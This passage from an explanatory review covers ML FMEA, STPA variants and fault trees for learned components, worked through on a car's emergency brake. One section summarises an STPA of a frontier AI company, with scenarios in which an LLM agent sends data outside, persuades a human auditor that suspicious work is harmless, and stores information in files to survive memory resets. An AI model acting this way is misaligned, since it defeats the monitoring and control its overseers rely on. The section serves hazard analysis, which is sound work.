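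The original pipeline has no labelling step, although the paper mentions cleaning up wrong labels during preprocessing. This is a serious gap for a camera network, because the annotators' labels determine what it learns to classify as a pedestrian. The developers knew of the problem, and at the event they described a team that responds to a dangerous error by collecting more training data, when the existing pictures were adequate but wrongly labelled. *The ML FMEA in Action*, a 2026 follow-up by Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, adds a step for creating the correct answers from which a network learns. It also adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system.

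### Two rows for the emergency brake

A team could analyse the camera network and its pipeline with one row each. All ratings are illustrative.

| | Trained model | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Item | camera network | step 10, validate model |
| Failure mode | reports a pedestrian within 50 m as background | the test does not reveal that the network misses too many pedestrians |
| Cause | few training pictures from rainy nights | test pictures come from the same drives as training pictures |
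| Effect | the car does not brake if the fusion step needs the camera's confirmation | the team releases the network |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
| Occurrence | 5 | 4 |
| Detection | 4 | 7 |
| RPN | 200 | 280 |
| Action | collect more rainy-night pictures and report their miss rate separately | keep all pictures from a drive on the same side of the split |

A developer can easily cause the pipeline failure by dividing all pictures at random between training and testing. Neighbouring camera pictures are almost identical, so many test pictures will have a near-copy among the training pictures. The network might then miss 4% of pedestrians in the test but 11% on unfamiliar streets, which is above the 7% limit. Schmitt and colleagues list this failure as validation on a "dependent or derivative test set" and recommend an independently collected one. Assigning each drive entirely to training or testing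 is cheaper but weaker, because different drives may still cover the same streets.

After the change, the team might lower the occurrence rating to 2 and the detection rating to 3. Severity stays at 10 because a missed pedestrian is as vulnerable as before. The new RPN is 60, so the failure mode would again rank below the flickering warning light.

The two rows are connected because severity ratings pass down from the system's FMEA to the ML FMEA and occurrence ratings pass up, as the developers explained at the Torc event. The pipeline row gets its severity rating of 10 from the injured pedestrian. The developers insist that ML FMEA does not replace a hazard and risk analysis, because a team that skipped that analysis would have no source for the severity ratings.

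Occurrence ratings are harder to pass upwards. The 4 in the pipeline row rates how often developers split their images badly, and the 5 in the model row rates how often the network misses a pedestrian. No formula converts one into the other. To find out how many misses a bad split hides, the team would have to train and test the network with both a good split and a bad one.

### What an occurrence rating measures

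In a factory, an occurrence rating roughly describes how many products have a defect, such as a loose bolt on one car in a thousand. A training pipeline produces one network, which the company copies into every car. If developers make a certain mistake in one project out of twenty, it affects either none of a project's cars or all of them. The same occurrence rating therefore represents a different kind of risk. The 2026 follow-up introduces special criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the traditional ones proved ambiguous for machine learning.

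Another problem with an occurrence rating for the trained network is that it depends on the roads as much as on the network. The network from the opening section misses 1.45% of pedestrians in a town with few rainy-night encounters and 4.6% in a town with many. Suppose the team's scale gives a 5 to miss rates between 1% and 2%, and a 6 to rates between 2% and 5%. The RPN of the model row is then 200 in the first town and 240 in the second, although the network is the same. If a relay's occurrence rating rose like that, engineers would look for a change in the relay.

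The occurrence rating of a confusion also depends on how often its true class appears. Suppose the camera network reports a pedestrian in one of every 100,000 empty pictures and misses 7% of the pedestrians for whom the car should brake. The camera takes 36,000 pictures an hour, nearly all of them empty, so it produces a false report about every three hours. If the car needs to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, a dangerous miss happens about once in 14,000 hours. False reports are therefore roughly 5,000 times as frequent as dangerous misses. Most of them will do no harm, because the radar finds nothing in the same place, but a team that copied its occurrence ratings from the percentages would wrongly rate the misses as more frequent.

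Smith and colleagues draw a related distinction between a single classification, which is either right or wrong, and classification accuracy, which is a frequency over a collection of inputs. An FMEA row names a single wrong output, but its occurrence rating comes from a collection, so the worksheet should identify that collection. One remedy is to give each condition, such as rain, its own row, with separate columns for the miss rate and the share of encounters. The team first has to measure the miss rates, which takes a great deal of testing when the events are rare. If the company later sells the car in a rainier town, the team only has to change the shares.

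### How well the adapted methods have been tested

FMEA has been used for decades, but the versions for machine learning are newer. In *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Martinez, Eguia and colleagues (2023) mapped how analysts apply fault trees and FMECA to systems with AI components. (FMECA is FMEA with an explicit analysis of how critical each failure is.) They found 24 primary sources, covering various safety-critical domains and functions, and compared their context, scope, considerations and maturity. They concluded that the proposed approaches needed more evidence from evaluations. They still expect the two techniques to remain the main ways to analyse failures, partly because several authorities recommend or require them.

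ML FMEA appeared after that survey, and the evidence for it comes from its developers. Five of the 2025 paper's six authors worked at Torc, and the sixth, Seifert, worked at TÜV Rheinland but had previously been at Torc. They called for a proof of concept as future work and told the audience at the virtual event that the paper was conceptual. The 2026 follow-up reports applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot and describes the method as "proven", but Schmitt and Pennar co-wrote both papers. No independent evaluation appears to have been published.

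Such an evaluation would not be hard to design. The organisers could plant defects in a pipeline, such as a leaky test set and a wrong labelling rule, and have two teams review it, with only one team using the template. If both teams found the same defects, the template would still be useful as a record for safety assessors, but would have little value for finding failures.

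## Finding unsafe control actions with STPA when the controller is learned

CFMEA has no row for a correct detection that makes the car brake dangerously, such as the detection of the woman behind the crash barrier. STPA covers such cases because analysts start from the brake command and look for situations in which it would be dangerous, whether or not a part has made an error. Leveson and Thomas (2018) cite the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example in the *STPA Handbook*. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, sensors in the legs picked up the vibration. The software treated this as a touchdown and switched off the engines 40 m above the surface. The sensors and the software did what their designers had specified, but the software requirements did not mention the false signals.

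### From losses to unsafe commands

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps (other authors often count the writing of safety requirements as a fifth). In the first step, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the emergency brake, the losses are the death or injury of a pedestrian and of people in vehicles. Two hazards can lead to them:

- H-1: the car approaches a pedestrian in its path too fast to stop in time
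- H-2: the car brakes hard although its path is clear

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, which is a diagram of controllers, commands and feedback. The brake controller sends the brake command to the brakes and receives the fusion step's estimate of what is ahead. The fusion step relies on the radar and the camera network. The driver is also a controller and can brake, accelerate or switch the system off.

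In the third step, analysts go through every command and identify when it would be an unsafe control action (UCA), assuming a worst-case environment. There are four types of UCA, and the brake command has examples of each.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| not provided | UCA-1: the brake controller does not provide the brake command when a pedestrian is in the car's path [H-1] |
| provided | UCA-2: the brake controller provides the brake command when the path is clear [H-2] |
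| too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: the brake controller provides the brake command when the pedestrian is already closer than the stopping distance [H-1] |
| stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-4: the brake controller stops providing the brake command while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian [H-1] |

Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context must be the true state of the road. "When the camera network reports an empty road" would be a mistake in UCA-1 because it gives a cause, which belongs in the fourth step. Analysts also disregard safeguards at this stage, so UCA-1 stays on the list even though the driver might brake in time. A command of the wrong strength counts as "provided", so braking at half force with a pedestrian 12 m ahead would be another entry beside UCA-2.

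The duration of a brake command matters because the car must brake for the whole stop. At 50 km/h the car takes 12 m to stop. If it starts braking 12 m from a pedestrian and releases the brakes after half a second, it is still travelling at 36 km/h with 6 m to go. This could happen if the network stops detecting the pedestrian at close range, where only part of her is in the image, and the controller then releases the brakes. The team can prevent this without changing the network by turning UCA-4 into a constraint on the hand-written controller, which must keep braking until the car has stopped or the path has stayed clear for a set time.

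### Explaining an unsafe command

In the fourth step, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or how a correct command could fail to take effect. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts them into four classes by the place where the control loop goes wrong. For UCA-1 and its equivalents, the team might write one scenario in each class:

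1. The controller receives a correct estimate and still does not brake, because its program gives priority to a driver who is pressing the accelerator.
2. The controller receives a wrong estimate, because the camera network reports an empty road in fog and the fusion step requires the camera's confirmation.
3. The controller sends the command, but the brakes do not receive it in time, because other messages have overloaded the connection.
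4. The brakes receive the command, but the car hardly slows down, because the road is icy.

The camera network contributes to hazards here through the feedback it provides. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies the four types to feedback as well as commands, so an analyst can record that the camera network fails to report a pedestrian, reports one who is not there, reports one too late, or stops reporting one too soon. CFMEA has rows for the first two errors but not the last two, because it analyzes one classification at a time.

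If a trained network replaces the fusion step and the brake controller and decides when to brake, the first scenario becomes the hardest to write. Thomas suggests asking engineers who know the controller why it would make such a decision, and in one real project they answered in under 15 minutes. For more rigour, he has analysts go through the controller's responsibilities, its decision rules, its process model (the state of the car and road that it assumes) and how it updates that model. Programmers can point to each of these in their code. A trained network's responsibilities come from its training objective, but no line of code contains its decision rule.

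A team may respond by putting a conventional safeguard around the network. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends at least one controller, automated or human, for each constraint the team wants to enforce. The analysts then repeat STPA with the new controller in the diagram, because a safeguard can also give unsafe commands. The paper's example is an output check that suppresses correct answers. In the car, a fog monitor could switch off the emergency brake in light mist, when the network still works well.

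### What earlier applications left out

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed how other researchers had applied STPA to systems that learn. Their search returned 144 papers, of which they kept 31. Road vehicles were by far the most common subject, followed by ships and robots. Seventeen of the papers modified STPA or combined it with another method, such as fault trees. Twenty-nine modelled only the system in operation, and two also modelled its development. All of them represented each component, including any neural network, as a single box in the diagram.

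Qi and colleagues consider both omissions serious. An operational diagram of the emergency brake can show that the camera network misses wheelchair users, but the cause may be an instruction given to annotators two years earlier. They argue that with ordinary software, information about operational failures is normally enough to find the causes.

The survey probably overstates how much researchers neglected neural networks. Its search terms included robotics and autonomous systems, and a robot that follows programmed rules has no trained layers to examine. One of the 31 papers, for example, analyses a conventional automatic brake. The finding about development is more troubling because every system has developers who can make mistakes.

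### DeepSTPA and the learned brake

To fill these gaps, Qi and colleagues developed DeepSTPA, which extends the control structure in two ways. The first extension covers the network's development through data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with developers as controllers and their design decisions as control actions. The second treats the network's layers as elements that pass information to one another. The remaining steps of STPA stay the same, except that "provided" gains four subtypes: wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed. All four are also HILLS guide words.

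The analysts' main example is an emergency brake with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. An agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and over many attempts it learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The brake uses a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Since the agent learns in simulation instead of from labelled pictures, the analysts replaced data preparation with environment preparation, in which developers build the simulated scenarios and write the reward function.

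The analysis lists five unsafe control actions:

- developers write an incomplete reward function
- developers choose a wrong hyperparameter
- the brake component does not provide the correct action signal
- a convolutional layer has too large a kernel (the window that it moves across its input) or too large a stride (the distance between positions of the window)
- the network's estimate of the best future reward differs from the true value

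Plain STPA can find the third, and DeepSTPA is supposed to explain it with the others. The reward function is the most convincing case. Suppose developers penalise the agent for hitting a pedestrian but not for braking on a clear road. The agent then has no penalty to avoid when it brakes for shadows, and the resulting ghost braking will look like a perception problem until someone reads the reward function. DeepSTPA lets analysts trace the brake command back through the diagram to the developers' decision not to penalise unnecessary braking.

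The other entries are less useful. Leveson and Thomas require every unsafe control action to have a context, because engineers would not include a command that was always unsafe. A "wrong" hyperparameter is unsafe in every context by definition, so developers can't learn from the entry which values to avoid. The kernel entry has the same weakness as "too few layers" in HILLS. A layer also can't change its kernel size, so calling the size a control action is odd.

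The safety requirements derived from the fifth entry are standard advice on training, such as varying the training data and adding intermediate rewards. One is to store past experiences and train on them again, although the diagram already contains a buffer for this. Another is to balance exploration, in which the agent tries other actions to learn from them, against using the best action it knows. Qi and colleagues suggest the ε-greedy method, which picks a random action with a small probability ε. The printed requirement doesn't include stopping exploration before the brake goes into a car. With ε at 1% and ten decisions a second, a brake that was still exploring would take a random action every ten seconds on average. "The agent explores while the car is on a public road" would be a proper unsafe control action, with a context and a clear remedy.

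Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with plain STPA on six attributes and rated both methods themselves. They judged that plain STPA identified hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively". They rated DeepSTPA high on time, cost and difficulty, and plain STPA low. For plain STPA they used another team's published analysis of the conventional brake, which has no neural network, so the comparison cannot show whether plain STPA would overlook one. They do not report how many hazards each method found or how long each analysis took. The comparison shows, as they acknowledge, that a larger diagram contains more commands to examine, but it does not show whether the extra entries make a brake safer.

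### RL-STPA: testing in place of explanation

Analysts can find out when a learned controller acts badly even if nobody can tell why it acts as it does. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, April 2026), published with US Army funding, applies this idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning that map observations directly to actions. The method defines losses and hazards as ordinary STPA does, but replaces the control structure with a timeline of the mission.

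The procedure runs in a loop:

1. Split the mission into phases, using successful runs, similarities in the network's activity and expert judgement.
2. Train the agent on the whole mission, then evaluate it on each phase separately.
3. Use the four types to describe what unsafe behaviour would look like in each phase.
4. Disturb the conditions step by step, for example with sensor noise, delayed actuators, wind or fog, and record when the agent fails.
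5. Restrict the conditions of use, or change the rewards and the training scenarios, and go back to the first step.

Senczyszyn and colleagues still train the agent on the whole mission because they want it to learn strategies that span several phases. Splitting only the evaluation preserves those strategies and makes the number of situations manageable.

They tried the method on a simulated delivery drone flying through a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and coming closer than that is the first hazard on their list. They split the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. In each run, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach the same distance on the other side.

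| Wind | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The paper reports 20 runs each in calm air and in 9 m/s wind, and the other percentages also fit 20 runs each. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded from the flight paths that the drone usually failed because it swerved too little, and that in wind it sometimes swerved too much. This doesn't explain why the network chose a weak manoeuvre, and they acknowledge that their causal understanding of its decisions remains limited.

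Their data don't support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 14% at 95% confidence. A drone with that failure rate would still complete 20 independent runs about one time in twenty. At 4.5 m/s the drone failed once in 20 runs, which allows a true failure rate of up to about 22%. Even at the observed rate of 5%, a drone flying past ten trees would arrive only about 60% of the time if each tree were an independent trial.

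The results in calm air are also worse than they look in the table, which counts only arrivals. The drone completed every run past the single tree, but it violated the minimum distance in some of them. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not count this as a loss scenario because the drone didn't hit anything. Yet they had defined the violation as a hazard, and said that in a worst-case analysis they would assume an unsafe control action leads to its hazard and so towards a loss. By that standard, the drone was unsafe even without wind. The table should also have counted the runs that kept the required distance.

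A limit of 4.5 m/s is also hard to defend because success fell from 95% to 55% between 4.5 and 9 m/s. The table has no value in between, so the drop could begin just above the limit. The paper reports no test that combined wind with several trees, although a forest will certainly have both.

For the last stage of the loop, the team added training in which the wind gets stronger, with 3 million time steps at each level, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. It left the results for a later paper, so it has found a weakness but has not yet shown that these changes fix it.

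For an emergency brake with a learned controller, the phases could be approaching, starting to brake, and holding the brakes until the car stops. Testers would increase the fog in each phase separately. A single test of whole encounters could easily miss a controller that starts braking correctly in fog but releases the brakes too early.

### STPA for an AI company

The learned controllers described so far move a car or a drone. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a company that develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The company's researchers use an agent based on a large language model to write code and run experiments. The agent can read sensitive files and visit web pages, and the company doesn't know whether the agent is trustworthy.

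The scenario comes from *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, which Korbak and colleagues published earlier in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and theirs concerns safeguards that should work even if the agent tries to defeat them. Mylius was therefore examining a research sketch, not an actual developer's safety case.

His control structure covers the company as well as the model. It includes a less capable model that checks the agent's work, a human auditor for suspicious cases, and a team that can shut the agent down. He lists six losses and 18 hazards, then follows one of each, the loss of intellectual property through an agent that sends sensitive data outside. From the resulting unsafe control actions he selects four to illustrate different kinds of cause, without claiming that they matter most. They lead to these loss scenarios:

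- The team detects an attempt to send data out but delays the shutdown, because the company wants to finish urgent research and security staff lack the authority to insist.
- A software bug leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, and nobody verifies that the reset worked.
- The agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless.
- The agent stores information in ordinary files and so keeps it across memory resets.

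The shutdown scenario would be hard to find in an analysis of the model alone, because the model does not contribute to the delay. The auditor scenario occurs only if the auditor is open to persuasion and the agent has a way to reach the auditor, and either condition is harmless without the other. A control diagram helps because it makes the analyst ask what passes between the agent and the auditor.

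Mylius says the analysis identified factors that would strengthen the safety case if its developers addressed them. He does not compare the two documents item by item, so the number of new scenarios is unknown. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding scenarios it omits is a weak test of STPA. Mylius also says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He proposes a better test, in which one or two people at a real developer carry out STPA on one threat and compare their list with the risks the company already knows.

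Some of his entries also fit the four types poorly. The memory-reset entry is listed under "not provided", although the software does send the command and the reset then fails. Under the handbook's method, a correct command that does not take effect belongs in the fourth step. The row therefore has no entry for a reset that the software never sends, and a reviewer who saw a full row could easily assume that the analyst had considered that case.

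Companies may object that this analysis takes too long. Mylius responds with a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas co-wrote the report on that pilot, so the estimate is not independent. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA took much less time and money than older methods in published comparisons, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) says the main limit on STPA is its cost rather than its value. That paper presents a tool that uses language models to help with the analysis. It also applies STPA to the tool itself, because a model that overlooks a hazard in a braking system is part of the safety problem.

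### No likelihoods

The main objection to STPA is that, like any hazard list, it doesn't estimate the likelihood of a loss or prove that the list of causes is complete. A team that has completed all four steps still can't say whether the emergency brake will fail once a year or once a century, so it has little basis for choosing between two expensive improvements.

Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, argues that nobody can predict likelihood with any accuracy, because new systems differ from old ones and people change how they use them. On this view, the missing likelihood estimate would be worthless anyway. The handbook gives the example of a manufacturer that calculated that cells in its aircraft batteries would vent once in ten million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Mylius makes a similar argument for frontier AI, where data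 are sparse and the worst outcomes have no precedent.

The reply is strong for the competitive pressure that delays a shutdown, because nobody has a record of such delays from which to calculate a rate. It is much weaker for a camera network, because a developer can show the network 10,000 pedestrians in fog and count how many it misses. The miss rate may differ on other roads, but it is far better than no estimate. Senczyszyn and colleagues' most useful result is also a set of frequencies, although they concluded too much from too few runs.

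Some supporters of STPA have looked for a substitute for probability. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, uses the effectiveness of the mitigation instead in a risk matrix. This helps a team rank its remaining problems, because a hazard mitigated only by a warning light would rank above one that the design rules out. But a hazard can be well mitigated and still be likely, or poorly mitigated and unlikely. A good safeguard may be insufficient against fog in a town that has it every morning, while a weak safeguard may be acceptable against something that almost never happens.

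### What "complete" covers

In defending STPA, Leveson and Thomas call its four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", meaning that no other type exists. Thomas says that the structure of his scenario classes can enable mathematical proofs of coverage. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, adds that the older methods rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, which would make them more likely than STPA to leave gaps.

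The claim that the four types are complete is plausible because a command is either absent or present, and if it is present, its content, timing or duration may be wrong. But the categories are too broad to identify the specific conditions that cause a network to fail. "The brake controller does not provide the brake command when a pedestrian is in the car's path" covers every missed pedestrian, regardless of why the network missed them, and the scenario class for wrong feedback includes every picture the network could misread. An analyst can prove that every missed pedestrian fits the scheme and still not know that umbrellas can cause the network to miss pedestrians.

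Thomas also reports that in every application so far, his new procedure found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. Most of the applications he lists come from MIT or its partners, and he does not give the number of scenarios in each. If his report is accurate, it is good evidence that the procedure helps. It also means that earlier analysts, some of them using STPA, finished their work without finding critical scenarios, and a later procedure may likewise find scenarios that his missed. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not claim completeness, and they warn that their tests may miss rare cases and anything the simulation leaves out.

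Any proof of coverage would also depend on the control diagram, which people draw. Suppose the manufacturer sends an update that replaces the camera network with a version whose scores are generally lower. The fusion step still uses the old threshold and starts to discard detections of real pedestrians. If the diagram covers only the car, it has no arrow for the update, and an analyst could fill in every type and every class without considering it. An incident caused through a route missing from the diagram is the clearest sign that the analysis used the wrong model of the system. DeepSTPA's development loops would include the update, which is a better argument for the method than its table of ratings.

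## Building fault trees that include performance limits as well as faults

A fault tree can supply the likelihoods that STPA leaves out if engineers can assign a probability to each cause. Engineers originally drew fault trees for parts that break, but a tree for the emergency brake also has to cover the functional insufficiencies of its camera network. Because the network receives ten pictures a second, the team has to decide what counts as missing a pedestrian.

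### A tree for "no braking for a pedestrian"

The analyst starts with the top event and asks what would be enough to cause it. Causes that are each sufficient alone go into an OR gate, and causes that must all occur together go into an AND gate. The analyst repeats this for each cause until reaching basic events, whose probabilities the team can estimate directly.

Suppose the fusion step makes the car brake if either sensor reports a pedestrian. A small tree could look like this, with illustrative probabilities per encounter:

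- No braking for a pedestrian (OR)
  - Both sensors miss her (AND)
    - The camera path misses her (OR)
      - C: the camera network does not detect her, 2%
      - H: the camera is broken, 0.01%
    - R: the radar misses her, 2%
  - F: the fusion step discards a correct detection, 0.001%
  - B: the brakes do not respond, 0.001%

A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. This tree has four minimal cut sets: {C, R}, {H, R}, {F} and {B}. F and B can each cause the top event alone, so the design has no backup for either.

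If the events are independent, two formulas are enough to calculate the probability of the top event:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The camera path misses 2.01% of pedestrians, both sensors together miss 0.040%, and the car fails to brake in 0.042% of encounters. Adding the probabilities of the four cut sets gives the same result to three digits, because events this rare hardly overlap. Software can also use importance measures to rank the basic events by their contribution.

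The gates depend on the fusion rule. If the fusion step brakes only when both sensors report a pedestrian, a miss by either one prevents braking, so the AND gate becomes an OR gate and the sensors' contribution rises from 0.04% to 3.97%. In the tree for ghost braking, the OR gate becomes an AND gate, because both sensors must now make a false report at once. A team that draws only one tree will probably choose the wrong rule.

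### Adding deficiencies and measures

A fault tree for a whole car is hard to maintain, so many analysts use component fault trees, in which each component has its own small tree, connected to the others through its inputs and outputs. For example, a "pedestrian missing" failure at the camera network's output becomes an input failure of the fusion step. Engineers can replace one component's tree without redrawing the rest.

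Marc Zeller of Siemens extended this method to performance limits with the Component Fault and Deficiency Tree (CFDT). Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (2023), starts from the formal definition of a component fault tree, which has six elements: input failure modes (IFM), output failure modes (OFM), basic events (B), gates (G), smaller trees nested inside the component (SubCFT) and connections (C). His definition of a CFDT has eight:

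CFDT = (IFM, OFM, B, D, M, G, SubCFDT, C′)

The two additions are D, a set of deficiencies, and M, a set of mitigating measures. Zeller defines a deficiency as a functional insufficiency together with the triggering condition that activates it, so "the network misses pedestrians in fog" would be one deficiency. The connections C′ can run from deficiencies and measures to gates, as they already do from basic events. The nested trees also become CFDTs.

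A patent on the method, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), gives an example in which an OR gate joins an internal hardware failure to the deficiencies of a machine-learning algorithm. An AND gate then joins the result to a measure called "runtime robustness detection". For the arithmetic to work, the input to the AND gate has to be the failure of that measure. If a monitor catches 90% of the camera network's misses, the remaining 10% pass through the gate, and the camera path's 2% falls to 0.2%.

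The patent also suggests extending the training data to reduce the misclassification of stop signs, but this measure doesn't fit the scheme. It would lower the probability of the deficiency itself, so a team that also entered it at the AND gate would count the benefit twice. The patent's other suggestion, a second camera, does belong at an AND gate, but the same fog would affect both cameras.

Each basic event at the bottom of the tree also needs a probability per encounter. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, which the FMEA section introduced, traces failures back to limitations in the training data. A shortage of training pictures from rainy nights, for example, explains why the network misses people, but it is a permanent property of the network, so it has no such probability. The basic event should be a miss during an encounter on a rainy night, with the shortage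 recorded in a note beside it.

### The PANORover

Siemens tried the method on the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, *PANORover*, 2021). A driver steers it by remote control, and it overrides the driver's commands when it detects an obstacle. The first version measured distance with infrared sensors. The version in Zeller's later case study uses ultrasonic sensors, a YOLO network that detects pedestrians in the camera image, and a fusion step, so it closely resembles the emergency brake.

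The team identified two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. They took an existing model of the rover's physical architecture and gave every component a CFDT element, working from the actuators back to the sensors. They then looked for cut sets, the combinations of failures and deficiencies that lead to either hazard. Zeller reports that these cut sets show where mitigation is missing, and that different experts can write the elements separately. The case study supports his claim that the method is feasible, but he does not compare the method's findings with those of an ordinary fault tree.

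The analysis was purely qualitative. According to the patent, analysts can attach probabilities to deficiencies and use known algorithms to calculate the probability of a hazard. Zeller said in 2023 that nobody yet had a way to quantify the deficiencies. These statements are compatible because the algorithms take the probabilities as inputs. He also questioned whether analysts should always combine an insufficiency and its triggering condition in one event. Combining them shortens the tree but can hide a shared cause. If "camera misses in fog" and "radar misses in fog" are two separate deficiencies, the tree has no event for the fog itself. The patent provides for "common cause deficiencies", but an analyst still has to notice and declare them.

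Other researchers combine fault trees with event trees, which start from one event and branch forward to its possible outcomes. Patel and colleagues mention work that extends both methods to cover performance limits in automated driving.

### From missed pictures to a missed pedestrian

The 2% in the tree is a probability per encounter, but developers usually measure errors per picture. A car that approaches a pedestrian for five seconds takes 50 pictures of her, and failing to detect her in one of them does no harm. The team therefore needs to know which sequences of errors are dangerous.

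*The missing link* calls such a description a misperception pattern. A pattern might cover every drive in which the detector misses the vehicle ahead in at least a certain number of pictures. It becomes a hazardous misperception pattern when the analyst pairs it with a driving scenario in which those errors cause a crash. The probability of a crash is then a product of three terms:

P(crash) = P(crash | pattern, scenario) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(scenario)

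In the case study, a car approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h and detects it with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, at ten frames a second. Physical analysis and simulation showed that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A tracker, which retains detected objects between frames, loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 of them to cause a dangerous interruption.

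The researchers next measured how often the detector misses a vehicle ahead in a single frame. It missed 5.2% in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. They replaced these rates with upper bounds at 99% confidence and assumed that misses in different frames are independent.

| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper bound | Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
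| ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

When each kind of scene is weighted by how common it is, the pattern occurs in at most about one approach in 10,000. Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of that figure, although the detector did slightly better in them than in other scenes. The upper bound is high only because the researchers had just 67 crowded frames, so most of the calculated risk comes from a shortage of test data. Collecting more crowded frames would probably lower the estimate more easily than improving the detector.

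The final bound on crashes from this pattern is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which at 36,000 frames an hour is equivalent to one crash every 126 hours of driving at 40 km/h. The true rate could be far lower, because the calculation assumes that every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash and that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection.

It could also be higher. *The missing link* points out that the detector may miss an unusual car in every frame, which would violate the independence assumption. Suppose one stopped car in a hundred is shaped so oddly that this happens. The pattern then occurs in at least 1% of approaches, a hundred times the calculated bound, even though the average miss rate per frame could still be 5.2%. The paper proposes a separate formula for unusual cars, but to use it the team must know which cars are unusual to the detector.

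### STEAM and MoSAFE

Two of the same researchers developed this idea into a general model of errors and a method for using it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, extend ISO 21448's account of how an insufficiency leads to harm. Their model, STEAM, describes dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle and dangerous errors of its components as patterns over time. MoSAFE then derives the component patterns from the vehicle patterns:

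1. Model the driving scenario and add deviations, such as interrupted braking, to find out which cause a crash and how severe it is.
2. Work backwards through the planner and the tracker to find every sequence of errors at their inputs that would produce those deviations.
3. If that set is hard to describe exactly, replace it with a simpler and larger set that contains it.
4. Test the neural component to measure how often it produces such a sequence.

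Engineers can reason backward through the logic of the planner and tracker, which are conventional software, but they have to stop at the network because nobody can work out which images would make it miss a car.

In the main example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 54 km/h and plans to brake gently for 15 seconds. It cannot crash if interruptions to its braking total less than 1.97 seconds. Interruptions totalling between 1.97 and 2.29 seconds can cause only a crash of the lowest severity class, while those totalling more than 3.57 seconds can cause a crash of the highest class. At ten frames a second, missed detections cannot cause a crash if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames.

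The resulting fault tree is a chain in which at least 19 missed detections in 150 frames lead to missing tracks, which lead to interrupted braking. The first event is necessary for the crash but may not be sufficient, because the tracker can bridge short gaps. Its probability is therefore an upper bound on the probability of the crash, and the team can turn it into a requirement for the detector. A limit on the average miss rate would treat 19 scattered misses and 19 consecutive ones as equally bad in every design.

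Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on real driving software in a detailed simulator, with a different set of speeds and delays. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe. In the simulator, the car had no collisions in 100 runs with 23 misses, but it crashed in 17% of runs with 24 and in all runs with 27. The prediction erred on the side of caution, mainly because in the model, the car accelerates as hard as it can while it does not see the obstacle. The test was not fully independent, though, because they used the model to choose when to insert the misses and tried only unbroken sequences, which are the worst case according to the model.

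When a tree has several inputs that could be wrong, the researchers combine them in the usual way. For example, missed tracks and underestimates of the car's own speed can each weaken its braking. The researchers treat these errors as rare and, in their system, independent, so the probability of hazardous braking is roughly the sum of the two errors' probabilities. They say it would be useful to have a pattern that covers redundant sensors together, such as a camera and a lidar that miss the same object, but they don't develop one.

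### Fog and the AND gate

Redundant sensors are where the independence assumption does the most damage. Suppose the camera network and the radar each miss 2% of pedestrians, counted per encounter. The AND gate gives

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

Now let fog be present in 5% of encounters and raise both miss rates to 30%. To keep each average at 2%, the miss rate without fog has to be 0.53%, since 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.53% = 2%. Assume that the sensors fail independently once the weather is known. Then

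P(both miss) = 0.05 × 0.30² + 0.95 × 0.0053² ≈ 0.0045, or 0.45%.

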